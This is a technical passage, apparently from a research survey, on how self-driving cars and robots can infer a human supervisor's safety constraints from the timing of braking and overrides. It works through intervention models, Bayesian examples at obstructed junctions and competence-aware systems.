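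Nobody steps in at exactly the same value of $V$ every time, so the model adds random error with a normal distribution. For interventions at $x_1,\dots,x_p$, a candidate value function has the likelihood

$$\prod_{i=1}^{p}\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{(V(x_i)-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The best-fitting $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the average and variance of $V$ at the points where the supervisor stepped in. The software computes both for each candidate $V$ in a prepared library and picks the candidate with the highest likelihood, which is the one whose values vary least across those points.

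Suppose the supervisor imagines a cyclist standing just out of sight in the car's path, and brakes once, 40 metres from the cyclist and at 50 km/h. They may believe the car can brake at only 2.4 m/s² and want no margin, or they may know it can brake at 6 m/s² and want 24 metres to spare. Where they brake at other speeds can show which explanation is right. The last two columns of this made-up example give the gap the car would leave under each belief about its brakes.

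| Speed | Supervisor brakes at | Gap at 2.4 m/s² | Gap at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 40 m | 0 m | 24 m |
| 40 km/h | 34 m | 8 m | 24 m |
| 30 km/h | 30 m | 16 m | 24 m |

The gap is nearly constant in the last column, so the software would infer that this supervisor judges the brakes correctly and wants a wide margin. The comparison is fair only if every candidate measures the gap on the same scale. A candidate that halved every value would also halve the variation, and would score better without explaining the interventions any better.

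McPherson and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that moved at a constant speed and could avoid obstacles only by turning. The candidates therefore differed in how sharply the supervisor thought a robot could turn. Twelve people took part, and the analysis covers eleven. They first steered a robot themselves for a minute. Then they watched robots drive towards obstacles and chose when to step in, which produced 440 intervention points. Finally, they supervised teams of robots crossing a screen with ten obstacles. A robot had an 80% chance of detecting an obstacle and steering around it. Otherwise it would crash unless the participant removed the obstacle. Participants lost half as many points for removing an obstacle as for a crash.

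Participants could tell whether a robot had noticed an obstacle only from how it moved, so a robot that turned late prompted needless interventions. Participants made an average of 12.5 needless interventions per trial when the robots turned at the edge of the true safe set, and 7.3 when the robots turned at the edge of the participant's own estimated safe set. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0328).

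The result supports the model as a description of people. From the earlier intervention points, McPherson and colleagues predicted that needless interventions would fall to 55% of their original level, and they fell to 58%. The result is weaker evidence that learning about each supervisor is worth the effort. A third group of robots treated obstacles as twice their real size, whoever was supervising, and their average of 4.7 was not significantly different from the result with the learned sets. The learned sets gave shorter detours for nine of the eleven participants, but participants did not clearly prefer them, and their trust in the robots did not measurably improve.

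About half of the needless interventions remained because the robots turned at the supervisor's average intervention point, and the supervisor acted earlier than that about half the time. Turning two standard deviations earlier would avoid more than 97% of the recorded intervention points but make detours longer. The equivalent for a car is slowing down somewhat earlier than the typical supervisor would brake.

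Applying the model to the junction requires deciding what counts as an obstacle. If the software lists only the road users it detects, there is nothing near the corner to avoid, and the supervisor's braking looks like a mistake. If it adds an imaginary cyclist behind the truck, as an occlusion-aware planner does, the braking point indicates how much room the supervisor wants. The model can't determine which list is right because it describes what the supervisor believes, and it would fit a supervisor who is wrong about the brakes as well as one who is right about the cyclist. McPherson and colleagues used it mainly to help robots avoid alarming people who underestimated them.

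Another limitation, Scobee points out, is that software learns where the boundary lies only when the supervisor thinks things are already going badly. That was a reason for also developing a method that infers constraints from successful demonstrations.

### A forecast of future cost

In the model that Poletti and colleagues proposed in 2023, there is no sharp boundary. The supervisor looks ahead, adds up the harm they expect if the car carries on, and becomes more likely to stop it as the total grows:

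$$P(\text{stop}\mid s,\pi)=1-\exp\left(-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\,\middle|\,s_0=s,\pi\right]\right).$$

Here $c$ is the cost of each state and action, as in a constrained Markov decision process, and $\pi$ is the policy the supervisor believes the car is following. The probability of a stop is zero if the supervisor expects no harm, and it approaches one as the expected harm grows.

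The parameter $\alpha$ determines how strongly the supervisor reacts to a given amount of expected harm. *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback* (Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin, 2023), a poster on the same work, calls $\alpha$ the supervisor's "worriedness". The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how far ahead the supervisor looks, and it can differ from the discount factor in the car's own objective.

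Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1 and the only danger is a cost of 1 that lies $k$ steps ahead. The formula reduces to $1-\exp(-\gamma^k)$, which gives these probabilities of a stop at each distance:

| Steps until the cost | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.56 |

The point at which the supervisor brakes fits the shorter horizon much better than the longer one, once the software takes account of the earlier steps at which the supervisor did nothing. With steps of 0.3 seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h is then about ten steps, or 40 metres, from the junction. At that step alone, a supervisor with the longer horizon ($\gamma=0.98$) has a 56% chance of stopping the car, compared with 10% for one with the shorter horizon ($\gamma=0.8$). But either supervisor could also have stopped the car at any earlier step. If the truck came into view 150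 metres away, the supervisor with $\gamma=0.98$ had less than one chance in a million of letting the car get as close as 40 metres, compared with about a 65% chance for the one with $\gamma=0.8$.

The parameters also depend on the length of a step. If the software checks twice as often, the supervisor in the model gets twice as many chances to act, so a $\gamma$ fitted at one rate is wrong at another. And since $\alpha$ and $c$ enter the formula only as a product, a nervous supervisor facing a small danger is indistinguishable from a calm one facing a large danger. Poletti and colleagues kept $\alpha$ at 1 in their experiments, which lets the software compare costs with one another but not learn how serious any of them is in absolute terms.

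To estimate the costs, the method describes each state by a list of features and assumes that the state's cost is a weighted sum of them, so only the weights are unknown. The software starts from an exponential prior, which favours small costs over large ones, and updates it using the states where the supervisor stopped the program and those where they did not. At the junction, a stop ten steps before the corner is about 6.5 times as likely if passing the truck at speed has a cost of 1 than if it has a cost of 0.1, assuming $\gamma=0.8$ and a long approach. If the two costs were equally plausible beforehand, the odds after the stop are about 6.5 to 1 in favour of the higher one.

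With many weights, the software can't check every combination, so it uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. This makes a small random change to the current weights and compares how well the old and new ones explain the data. It always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a change for the worse, so over many repetitions it visits each combination roughly in proportion to its probability. This gives a range of plausible costs rather than a single estimate. The program then maximises its reward minus the estimated cost, so the method uses a penalty, although Poletti and colleagues describe it as learning constraints.

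The method was tested in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for studying safe learning, where a small robot had to reach a goal on a plane with five hazards. The robot first learned to reach the goal quickly, with no knowledge of the hazards, and then went through 100 rounds of feedback with ten pieces of feedback in each. Afterwards it violated fewer constraints and collected about five times as much reward as the best program trained without feedback, even though that program had trained on the basic task for up to eleven times as many epochs. However, the supervisor was a computer program that followed the formula exactly, with $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=0.8$. The experiment therefore shows that the software can recover the hazards when its model of the supervisor is right, but it provides no evidence about human supervisors.

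Poletti and colleagues surveyed 100 volunteers online. Each watched nine videos of the robot, which hit at most one hazard per video, and reported whether and when they would have stopped it. The researchers compared the answers for four videos with the model's stopping times at $\gamma$ values of 0.7, 0.9, 0.97 and 0.98. At least one of these stopping times was close to the volunteers' median in every video except the second.

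This is a fairly lenient test, because the best value could differ from one video to the next. If people looked further ahead in one video than in another, a single $\gamma$ fitted to all their interventions would be wrong for both. The volunteers also had nothing at stake. A supervisor in a moving car may brake sooner because waiting is frightening, or later because stopping unnecessarily annoys the drivers behind.

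### Would the supervisor brake at 30 km/h?

We can tell the models apart by what they predict would happen if the car approached the same truck at 30 km/h. The literal labels don't cover this case, since nobody has labelled that speed.

In the boundary model, whether the supervisor would brake again depends on why they braked the first time. A supervisor who wanted a 24-metre margin would brake again about 30 metres away. One who wanted no margin but thought the brakes were weak would wait until about 14 metres away. The side street comes into view at 15 metres, so this supervisor would see that it was empty and let the car through.

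The forecast model gives a probability instead. If the cost of passing the truck rises with the square of the speed, it is about a third as large at 30 km/h as at 50. With $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=0.8$, the supervisor would let the car reach the corner about one time in four at 30 km/h, compared with one in fifty at 50 km/h. A test fleet could easily check such predictions by varying the approach speed and recording where people brake, at speeds that are safe under all three assumptions.

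### Newer tests on people

Later researchers have added things that the earlier models left out. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, assume that stepping in takes effort and that people do it only when they expect to do considerably better than the robot. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward that would follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The probability that the supervisor steps in to take action $a_h$ is then

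$$\Phi\left(Q(s,a_h)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}[Q(s,a')]-e\right),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is what the supervisor expects the robot to do, $e$ is the effort of stepping in, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Their example is a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a kitchen counter. People are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, even if they are equally sure that the robot will knock it over.

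The expectation term matters for cars. Suppose slowing at the truck is 2 units better than holding speed, and braking takes the supervisor 1 unit of effort. If the supervisor is certain the car will hold its speed, they brake with probability 0.84. If they think there is an even chance it will slow down by itself, the probability falls to 0.5. The supervisor would therefore intervene less often when a car that usually slows at blocked corners fails to do so. Software that ignored the supervisor's expectations would treat these missing interventions as approval.

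Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten people who supervised a robot arm fitting a block through a hole. The model predicted interventions more accurately than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and more accurately than always predicting no intervention, which would have been right 60–70% of the time. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model assumes the supervisor has an accurate picture of the robot, and that it uses only the current state, although a person might wait to see whether the robot corrects itself.

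Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, examined this last point with much more data, 3,585 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm that put shaped blocks into matching holes. They trained one neural network to predict the timing of corrections from seven measures of the robot's motion, including its distance from the goal, how directly it was heading there, and how predictable its destination was to an onlooker. A second network used only the efficiency of the path, to represent the common assumption that people become exponentially more likely to step in as the robot's behaviour gets worse. The first network predicted corrections better, especially late ones, although both did worse as corrections came later. No single measure accounted for most of the difference, and leaving out the distance to the goal improved the predictions in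 most comparisons.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people respond to how the robot has been moving as well as to where it is. At the junction, a supervisor might accept 50 km/h at 40 metres if the car had already begun to slow, but brake if it had held its speed. A label that records only position and speed does not distinguish these cases. Engineers can partly fix this by adding the last few seconds of motion to the state, but the software then has more to learn from the same number of interventions.

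They also tested when the timing of a correction is useful. When a correction had only just started, its timing helped the software guess where the person was going to move the arm. Once the person had let go, the timing added nothing, because people usually let go very close to the right hole. Pressing the brake is more like the start of a correction than the end of one, so timing should be more useful there than in a takeover.

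A more basic problem is that people also intervene for reasons other than danger. *Q-OIL* (November 2026), a paper on learning from interventions, reports that eight people with experience operating robots supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks and tended to take over when its progress stalled. Their actions were better than the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections. Mistakes in a simulator hurt nobody, so impatience probably causes a smaller share of interventions in a moving car. But supervisors of cars get impatient too. If the car crept past the truck at 10 km/h and the supervisor pressed the accelerator, every model that treats interventions as signs of danger would classify the slow crossing as unsafe. Driving software can avoid this mistake by treating braking as possible evidence of danger and acceleration as possible evidence that the car was too cautious.

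## Interventions made before the danger is reached

A supervisor who brakes purely for safety may be reacting to something that hasn't happened yet. For example, they may brake 40 metres before a junction because a side street there is hidden from view. If the software treats the braking as an objection to what the car was doing at that moment, it wrongly learns that the car was driving unsafely on an ordinary stretch of road, and it learns nothing about the hidden side street.

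Connor Basich's 2023 dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, distinguishes reactive interventions, which depend on what the car is doing now, from proactive ones, which depend on what the supervisor expects it to do soon. Its earlier methods assume that people give feedback on the system's current state and action, while its last method allows for feedback on what they expect the system to do in the near future.

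To state this exactly, let $C$ be the set of state–action pairs that the supervisor's constraint forbids, such as passing a hidden side street at 50 km/h. A purely reactive supervisor intervenes at time $t$ when

$$(s_t,a_t)\in C.$$

A proactive supervisor who looks $h$ steps ahead intervenes when

$$(\hat s_{t+k},\hat a_{t+k})\in C\quad\text{for some }k\in\{0,1,\dots,h\},$$

where the hats mark the supervisor's predictions. The stop-feedback formula in the previous section is a probabilistic relative of this rule, in which more distant harm counts for less. If $h$ is zero, the second rule reduces to the first. Software that allows for proactive interventions can therefore still learn from a reactive supervisor, but software that assumes reactive ones will misread a supervisor who looks ahead.

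Other researchers use "reactive" and "proactive" differently. A "proactive" intervention can also be one that the robot requests before it gets stuck, and *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists both terms under engagement. Here, they refer only to which moment the supervisor objects to.

### Blaming the wrong stretch of road

Software that assumes a reactive supervisor has the same problem as the literal labels in the previous section. It marks 50 km/h as forbidden at 40 metres, so the car slows there and then speeds up again. A car that drops to 40 km/h and accelerates at 2 m/s² is back at 50 km/h after about 17 metres, so it passes the truck as fast as before.

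The supervisor would presumably brake again, perhaps at 30 metres this time, and the software would mark that point too. After enough repetitions, the marked points would cover the whole approach and the car would cross this junction slowly. The software can therefore produce the right behaviour at a fixed place for the wrong reason, though this takes several extra interventions. The mistake becomes obvious at a hidden junction across town, where no point is marked and the car drives in at 50 km/h.

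Describing the marked points by their features instead of their map coordinates may not help. Suppose the supervisor brakes once 40 metres before a truck and once 32 metres before a hedge. If the features describe only the car's immediate surroundings, the two points share a straight, clear road and a speed near 50 km/h. Much of the city fits that description. The software may learn to drive slowly on clear, straight roads and still not learn to slow down at a blocked corner.

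Better features reduce the error. If each state includes the distance to the next corner and how much of the side street is visible, the software can learn not to drive at 50 km/h when it is 40 metres from a corner with a blocked view. This rule would also apply to other such corners, but it would still forbid 50 km/h on the approach and allow it at the corner itself.

Driver assistance systems in ordinary cars raise the same question of which stretch of road a correction applies to. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, treat takeovers as feedback about where a driving function departs from the driver's personal preferences, and use them to adjust its speed profile, the speeds it plans for the road ahead. Changing the speed at the place where the driver acted may be good enough for comfort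 on a daily commute, since the same driver will pass it again, but a safety requirement also has to hold on roads where nobody has yet corrected the car.

### Learning a constraint set from early interventions

Basich and colleagues designed their 2023 method for this problem. The summary on the *Research* page of Zilberstein's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst describes a planning agent that knows its nominal reward but not the constraints on its behaviour. The agent must infer these constraints from sparse human interventions, which may be proactive, without any full or partial demonstrations. The method makes only minimal assumptions about the human.

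These conditions fit the junction well, because the supervisor pressed the brake once and never showed the car how to pass the truck. The models in the previous section, by contrast, require a known or estimated value for how far ahead the supervisor looks or how strong the supervisor thinks the brakes are.

Knowing the nominal reward is particularly useful when people intervene early. Because the supervisor stopped the car before the junction, there is no recording of it passing the truck at 50 km/h. But the software can use the nominal reward to calculate that the car would have done so, and then compare each candidate constraint with the whole planned path instead of only the point where the supervisor braked.

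Suppose a simplified supervisor looks three seconds ahead, never misses a danger and never brakes without cause. Each intervention then means that the car was about to do at least one forbidden thing in the next three seconds. If the software divides time into steps of 0.3 seconds, braking at 40 metres means that at least one of about ten planned state–action pairs, from the clear road at 40 metres to the corner, is forbidden.

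Suppose the car then drives through an open junction at 50 km/h and the supervisor does not intervene. This implies that everything on that path is safe, including driving at 50 km/h on a clear road 40, 30 or 20 metres before a junction. The main remaining explanation for the intervention in the first drive is that passing a hidden side street at 50 km/h is unsafe. Laboratories use similar reasoning when they pool blood samples to save on tests. A positive result means that at least one person in the pool is infected, and a negative result means that nobody is.

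If the software assumes less about the supervisor, it has to consider more places where the danger might be. At 50 km/h, a supervisor who might be looking up to five seconds ahead could be reacting to anything in the next 69 metres, from 40 metres before the junction to 29 metres past it. That stretch could include a pedestrian crossing on the far side, which the software would need more drives to rule out. Minimal assumptions therefore protect against a confident mistake about the supervisor, but they usually increase the amount of data needed.

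Basich and colleagues give theoretical bounds on their method's performance and test it empirically. In the tests, the method learned a constraint set with high accuracy, and the set generalised well to new environments within the same domain, meaning other instances of the same kind of task. Methods that considered only reactive feedback learned an incorrect set that generalised poorly, making constraint violations more likely in new environments.

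A method that makes a false assumption about people performs worse, as expected, but the more useful finding is that it also performs worse in new environments. A carmaker that tested a reactive learner only on the roads where supervisors had trained it could miss this problem, because repeated interventions there can eventually correct its behaviour at each junction.

*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) points out that the constraint-set approach, like several others, cannot infer constraints of varying magnitude. The set can record that passing the truck at 50 km/h and at 35 km/h are both forbidden, but not that the first is much worse. This matters when every option is bad, for example when the car must either pass slightly too fast or brake hard in front of a van following too closely.

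Judging the whole drive also avoids blaming a single moment. *Planning and Learning for Non-Markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Kamath, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) does this with software that learns to predict how severe the side effects of an entire sequence of states and actions will be. It can therefore represent harm that depends on what the car did earlier. However, it learns from sequences whose severity is already known, and an intervention ends the sequence before the harm occurs.

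To carry over to a new town, a constraint also has to be expressed in terms that apply there. Deane and Ray's *Symplex* uses logical rules for this purpose, and the rules can have exceptions. The software learns norms by exploring and imitating experts, without using interventions. A suitable rule for the junction might be to slow down at an obstructed intersection unless the side street is closed to traffic.

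### Three explanations for the same braking

Human supervisors miss dangers and sometimes brake unnecessarily, so the software has to estimate how probable each candidate constraint is instead of ruling candidates out. The following invented example uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple.

A car approaches three intersections, A, B and C, in turn at 50 km/h. The supervisor brakes before A and C, which are obstructed, but does nothing at B, which is open. The software initially assigns equal probability to three explanations: only A is dangerous, all obstructed intersections are dangerous, or all intersections are dangerous.

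In the example, the software assumes that the supervisor brakes with probability 0.6 on the way to an intersection they consider dangerous and 0.05 on the way to any other. The 0.6 allows for missed dangers, and the 0.05 allows for needless braking. The software allows for proactive interventions by counting braking anywhere on the approach as a response to the intersection ahead.

Under each explanation, the probability of what happened on all three approaches is the product of the probabilities for the individual approaches. The explanations started out equally probable, so dividing each product by the sum of the products, 0.5145, gives that explanation's new probability.

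| Explanation | Brakes at A | Doesn't brake at B | Brakes at C | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is dangerous | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0285 | 0.06 |
| Obstructed intersections are | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.342 | 0.66 |
| All intersections are | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.144 | 0.28 |

The braking at A doesn't change the probabilities, because it is equally likely under all three explanations. The uneventful approach to B lowers the probability that all intersections are dangerous from 0.33 to 0.17 and raises the other two to 0.41 each. The braking at C then makes it much less likely that only A is dangerous, because the supervisor would have had just a 5% chance of braking at C if that were true.

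If the car passes another open intersection, D, and the supervisor again does nothing, the probabilities become 0.07, 0.79 and 0.14. The explanation that only A is dangerous gains slightly because it and the explanation about obstructed intersections share the probability that the remaining explanation loses. D provides no evidence for the first of these over the second.

Most of the evidence comes from the braking at C, which is 12 times as likely if obstructed intersections are dangerous as if only A is. An uneventful approach to an open intersection shifts the odds from "all" toward "obstructed" by a factor of only about 2.4, because even a supervisor who considered the intersection dangerous would fail to brake 40% of the time. It takes nearly three uneventful approaches to provide as much evidence as one intervention like the one at C.

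The result therefore depends heavily on how attentive the supervisor is. If they braked for 90% of the intersections they considered dangerous, the explanation about obstructed intersections would reach a probability of 0.86 after A, B and C. If they braked for only 30%, it would reach 0.53, and the explanation that all intersections are dangerous would have 0.39.

For driving, what the explanations imply about the next intersection matters more than the explanations themselves. After D, the chance that the supervisor would consider a new intersection dangerous is 93% if it is obstructed, because two of the explanations imply that it is dangerous, and 14% if it is open. If slowing down adds 1.5 seconds, it is worthwhile even at an open intersection as long as an unwanted fast crossing is at least as bad as about 11 seconds of delay. The chance that all intersections are dangerous would fall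 below 1% only after six uneventful approaches to open intersections, counting B and D.

However, the car gets evidence from these intersections only if it approaches them at 50 km/h. If it slowed down everywhere to be safe, the supervisor would have no reason to brake under any of the explanations, and the car might never learn that its caution was unnecessary. Developers would have to let the car keep crossing some open intersections at normal speed, with a supervisor ready to brake.

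The same data mislead software that assumes reactive interventions. If the software describes only the road around the car, the clear stretches before A and B look the same, so it cannot represent the explanation about obstructed intersections. It can attribute the interventions only to the particular stretch before A or to the stretch before every intersection. In the example, these two explanations fit the data exactly as well as "only A" and "all intersections" do.

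After A, B and C, this software would give a probability of 0.83 to the stretch before every intersection, and would slow down at all of them. After two more uneventful approaches to open intersections, it would slightly favour the stretch before A, at 0.53, and might drive into all the other intersections at full speed. The next intervention at an obstructed intersection would then shift probability back to the stretch before every intersection. More data can't resolve this, because the correct explanation isn't on the list.

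### What the supervisor expected the car to do

The example assumes that the supervisor expected the car to cross every intersection at 50 km/h. This is a serious weakness, because a supervisor who intervenes proactively is responding to their own prediction, and the recording contains only what the car actually did. The car's plan is available from the software, but the supervisor may have expected something else.

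*Explicable Policy Search* explains where such differences come from. A person predicts an agent's behaviour from their own understanding of how the world responds to its actions and from what they would want it to achieve. The agent plans with its own model of the world and its own objective, and either may differ from the person's. A supervisor may misjudge a car's brakes, as in the previous section, or may understand the brakes well but be wrong about when the car plans to use them.

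People's feedback seems to depend on how they have seen the learner behave. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested the common assumption that a trainer's response to a decision depends only on the behaviour they want to teach, and found that the learner's current policy also influenced whether people gave positive or negative feedback. The study concerned trainers who approve or disapprove of decisions, but a supervisor who decides whether to brake has even more reason to consider what the machine usually does.

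A supervisor who wrongly expects the car not to slow down can make it too cautious. Suppose the car has already learned to pass the truck at 31 km/h and plans to brake at a firm 4 m/s². It must reach that speed 15 metres before the crossing point, so it will start braking about 30 metres before the point. At 40 metres it looks like a car that isn't going to slow down, and the supervisor brakes 0.7 seconds before the car would have.

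If the software assumes that the supervisor knew the plan, it has to conclude that even 31 km/h is too fast. It might try 20 km/h next, but with the same firm braking it would start to slow at 35 metres and the supervisor would step in again. Even a car that planned to stop 15 metres short of the crossing point would start braking at only 39 metres. No planned speed would prevent the intervention, because the car brakes too late for the supervisor to be sure that it will slow down.

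The opposite error, mentioned earlier with Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, is to mistake a trusting supervisor's inaction for approval. Suppose the car in the example passes three more obstructed intersections at 50 km/h, and each time the supervisor expects it to slow and doesn't react in time. The probability that obstructed intersections are dangerous falls from 0.79 to 0.44, and the probability that only A is dangerous rises from 0.07 to 0.49. The wrong explanation now has the higher probability, even though the supervisor's view of obstructed intersections hasn't changed.

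The software can allow for its ignorance. If there is an even chance that the supervisor expects the car to slow down by itself, the probability of braking before a dangerous intersection is

$$0.5\times0.6+0.5\times0.05=0.325$$

instead of 0.6. Recalculating the first three approaches with this figure gives 0.08, 0.54 and 0.38. The explanation about obstructed intersections still leads, but by much less. This is a more honest result, although it relies on a guess about how often supervisors expect the car to slow down, and the right figure will differ between someone on their first day and someone who has supervised the car for months.

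### Announcing the plan

The car could reduce the guesswork by announcing what it is about to do. For example, it might say "slowing for blocked corner" 70 metres before the junction, about five seconds away at 50 km/h. If the supervisor hears, understands and believes the message, they will expect what the car plans to do. An intervention is then much better evidence that they object to the plan itself.

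Announcements would also let researchers test whether a supervisor is reactive or proactive. Suppose the car always plans to slow down late, and announces this on 20 of 40 otherwise identical approaches. A reactive supervisor would brake equally often with and without the announcement, because the car is doing the same thing at 40 metres. If the probabilities in the example held, a proactive supervisor who was satisfied with the plan would brake about 12 times without the announcement and once with it. The supervisor would first need enough experience to know that the car does what it announces, since a proactive supervisor who ignored the announcements would look reactive.

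Choosing which messages to send is itself a planning problem. *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024) models an agent that uses both its actions and explicit messages to influence an observer's beliefs. Those beliefs depend on everything the observer has seen so far, so finding the best policy is intractable in the worst case. Planning the messages separately from the other actions reduces the difficulty. A car's plan can also change several times in the three seconds before a junction. Too many messages would distract the supervisor from the road, and a message about a plan the car has already abandoned is worse than no message.

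The car's movements can make its intentions clear. If it started slowing 50 metres from the crossing point, it could reach 31 km/h in time by braking at only 1.7 m/s², and it would already be down to about 45 km/h at the point where the supervisor usually steps in. Such behaviour is called legible because an observer can infer the intention behind it. Miura, Cohen and Zilberstein (2021) developed a way to plan legible behaviour in environments where actions have uncertain results, and found initial evidence that people interpret it better. At the junction, slowing early adds a little time to the journey but makes the supervisor's inaction more informative. If they let the car continue, they have probably seen that it is slowing and accepted it.

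Keeping the policy fixed should also help. A supervisor who has watched the same software for several weeks will usually know whether it slows down at blocked corners. But developers collect interventions to change the policy, and each update makes some of that experience out of date. After an update that teaches the car to slow down, supervisors may keep braking for a while out of habit, and the software could wrongly learn to drive slower still. Developers can reduce the problem by updating in batches, telling supervisors what has changed, and recording which version was driving at each intervention. They would also have to be careful when combining interventions from different versions, since MacGlashan and colleagues' result suggests that the same person can respond differently to the same decision under a different policy.

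Even a fully informed supervisor can misunderstand what a plan will lead to. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) illustrates this with an agent that can press either of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who is confused about the switches may specify a reward that leads to the unsafe state while trying to achieve the safe one. Similarly, someone may know that the car will pass the truck at 31 km/h and still step in because they misjudge the car's brakes.

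After the drive, the developers could have the car show the supervisor a recording of the approach and ask what they had expected it to do and whether the hidden side street was the reason for braking. The answers could settle in a minute what might otherwise take many intersections to work out. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) tests a related idea. An agent explains the reward it has learned, a tester signals whether the explanation is acceptable, and the agent offers alternatives if it isn't. The method was effective in five domains. It may also suit drivers who can't state their own rules, since they may still recognise a wrong one when it is shown to them.

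The car can announce its plan, but the supervisor was also predicting who might come out from behind the truck, which the car can't announce.

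## Whether the car can represent what the human reacted to

The supervisor at the parked truck braked because so little of the side street was visible. Software can learn this only if its record of the approach includes some measure of how much of the side street is visible. The record in the previous section's example did, because every intersection was labelled open or obstructed. A car that records only its speed, the colour of the signal and the distance to the intersection has no such label.

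Two approaches to green lights then produce the same log entry: 50 km/h, green, 40 metres. The supervisor brakes at one because a truck hides the side street, but does nothing at the other, where the view is open. If the car makes 100 such approaches, 20 of them to blocked corners, and the supervisor again brakes for 60% of the blocked ones and 5% of the open ones, the log will show 16 interventions in 100 identical situations. The software can at best predict a 16% chance of braking every time and treat the remaining variation as noise. The car must also drive the same way at both junctions, so it either slows down at every green light or passes the truck at 50 km/h.

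### Systems that learn when to ask for help

Research on competence-aware systems offers one way to use this apparent noise. These systems decide how much human involvement they need each time they choose an action. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) introduced them with four levels of autonomy. With no autonomy, a human carries out the action. With verified autonomy, the system asks for approval before it acts. With supervised autonomy, it acts while a human watches and can override it, as at the junction. With unsupervised autonomy, it acts alone.

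The system learns a feedback profile, $\lambda(\sigma\mid s,a)$, from experience. This is the probability that the human will respond with signal $\sigma$ (approval, disapproval, an override or nothing) when the system takes action $a$ in state $s$ at a given level. The planner then looks for the combination of actions and levels with the lowest total penalty, including a penalty for the human's effort. Under a rule called gated exploration, the system has to ask a human before it tries a level it does not yet have permission to use.

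Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Systems*, tested the idea on simulated driving. In their route-planning test, supervision costs 1 unit and asking for approval costs 2. A refusal costs another 3, and an override another 10. Combining these costs with the invented figures above, and ignoring the cost of whatever the car does after a refusal, gives the following:

| Junction | Chance of objection | Cost under supervision | Cost of asking first |
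|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 0.60 | 7.00 | 3.80 |
| Open | 0.05 | 1.50 | 2.15 |
| Car can't tell which | 0.16 | 2.60 | 2.48 |

A car that can't tell the junctions apart would ask at all 100 of them. With a measure of visibility it would ask at only 20, and the average cost per junction would fall from 2.48 to 1.96. (Three seconds before a junction is rather late for a question. In a second test, which involved second-by-second decisions, Basich and colleagues left out the ask-first level for that reason.)

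Such a system learns where a human will object, but not how to drive in a way that avoids the objection. On a simulated map of Amherst, Massachusetts, it learned to avoid areas with many pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads. It doesn't need to know why a restriction exists, which Basich and colleagues consider an advantage because people may know about risks that the system can't detect, such as black ice. For a car that has to infer the supervisor's constraint, the search for missing features is the more useful part of the research.

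### Treating inconsistency as a clue

In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) assume that a human responds to the same situation in the same way nearly every time. If the responses to one situation look random, the human is probably using information that the system's model leaves out. The 2022 paper calls the resulting procedure iterative state space refinement.

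A car usually has access to more features than its planner uses, because each extra feature multiplies the number of states. The procedure searches the unused ones. It starts by looking for a state and action where no response is predictable,

$$\max_{\sigma}\lambda(\sigma\mid s,a)\le 1-\delta,$$

where $\delta$ sets how much unpredictability the designers will tolerate. At the green lights the likeliest response is nothing, at 84%, so the state qualifies if the designers want 90%. The software then checks that the pattern isn't just bad luck. A supervisor who left the car alone 95% of the time would produce 16 or more overrides in 100 approaches only about once in 27,000 tries.

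Next, the software splits its records into a training set and a test set, and ranks the unused features by how well they predict the responses in that state. Suppose they are the visible length of the side street, the weather and the day of the week. In the example, the correlation between a blocked view and braking is 0.60, while the other two features would presumably score near zero. The software retrains its feedback profile with each promising feature added and compares the results on the test set. It adopts the best one if the predictions improve by more than a chosen threshold. The state then splits into two, with a 60% chance of braking at blocked corners and 5% at open ones, and the search begins again.

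A 60% chance of braking is still unpredictable, so the software would keep looking for another feature to explain why this supervisor did not brake at some blocked corners. There may be one, such as how busy the side street is. But the supervisor may have been inattentive, and then only the test set keeps the software from adopting an accidental pattern. The method treats both cases as missing information because it assumes that inattention is rare.

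Basich and colleagues prove that the unpredictable states eventually disappear if the human is consistent, every situation keeps recurring, and the car has access to every feature the human uses. The last condition is the hardest to meet. If the car never computes how much of the side street it can see, the procedure will correctly flag the green lights as unpredictable but find no feature that explains the human's reactions to them.

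Such gaps may be common. The same paper analyses overrides by two safety drivers in a real prototype vehicle and reports that the relevant features differed considerably between them. According to the text, no feature in the car's model correlated more strongly than 0.4 with any type of override, although one entry in the table is −0.549. Weak correlations don't prove that a feature is missing, because if a driver brakes only when two recorded conditions occur together, the braking may correlate only weakly with each of them.

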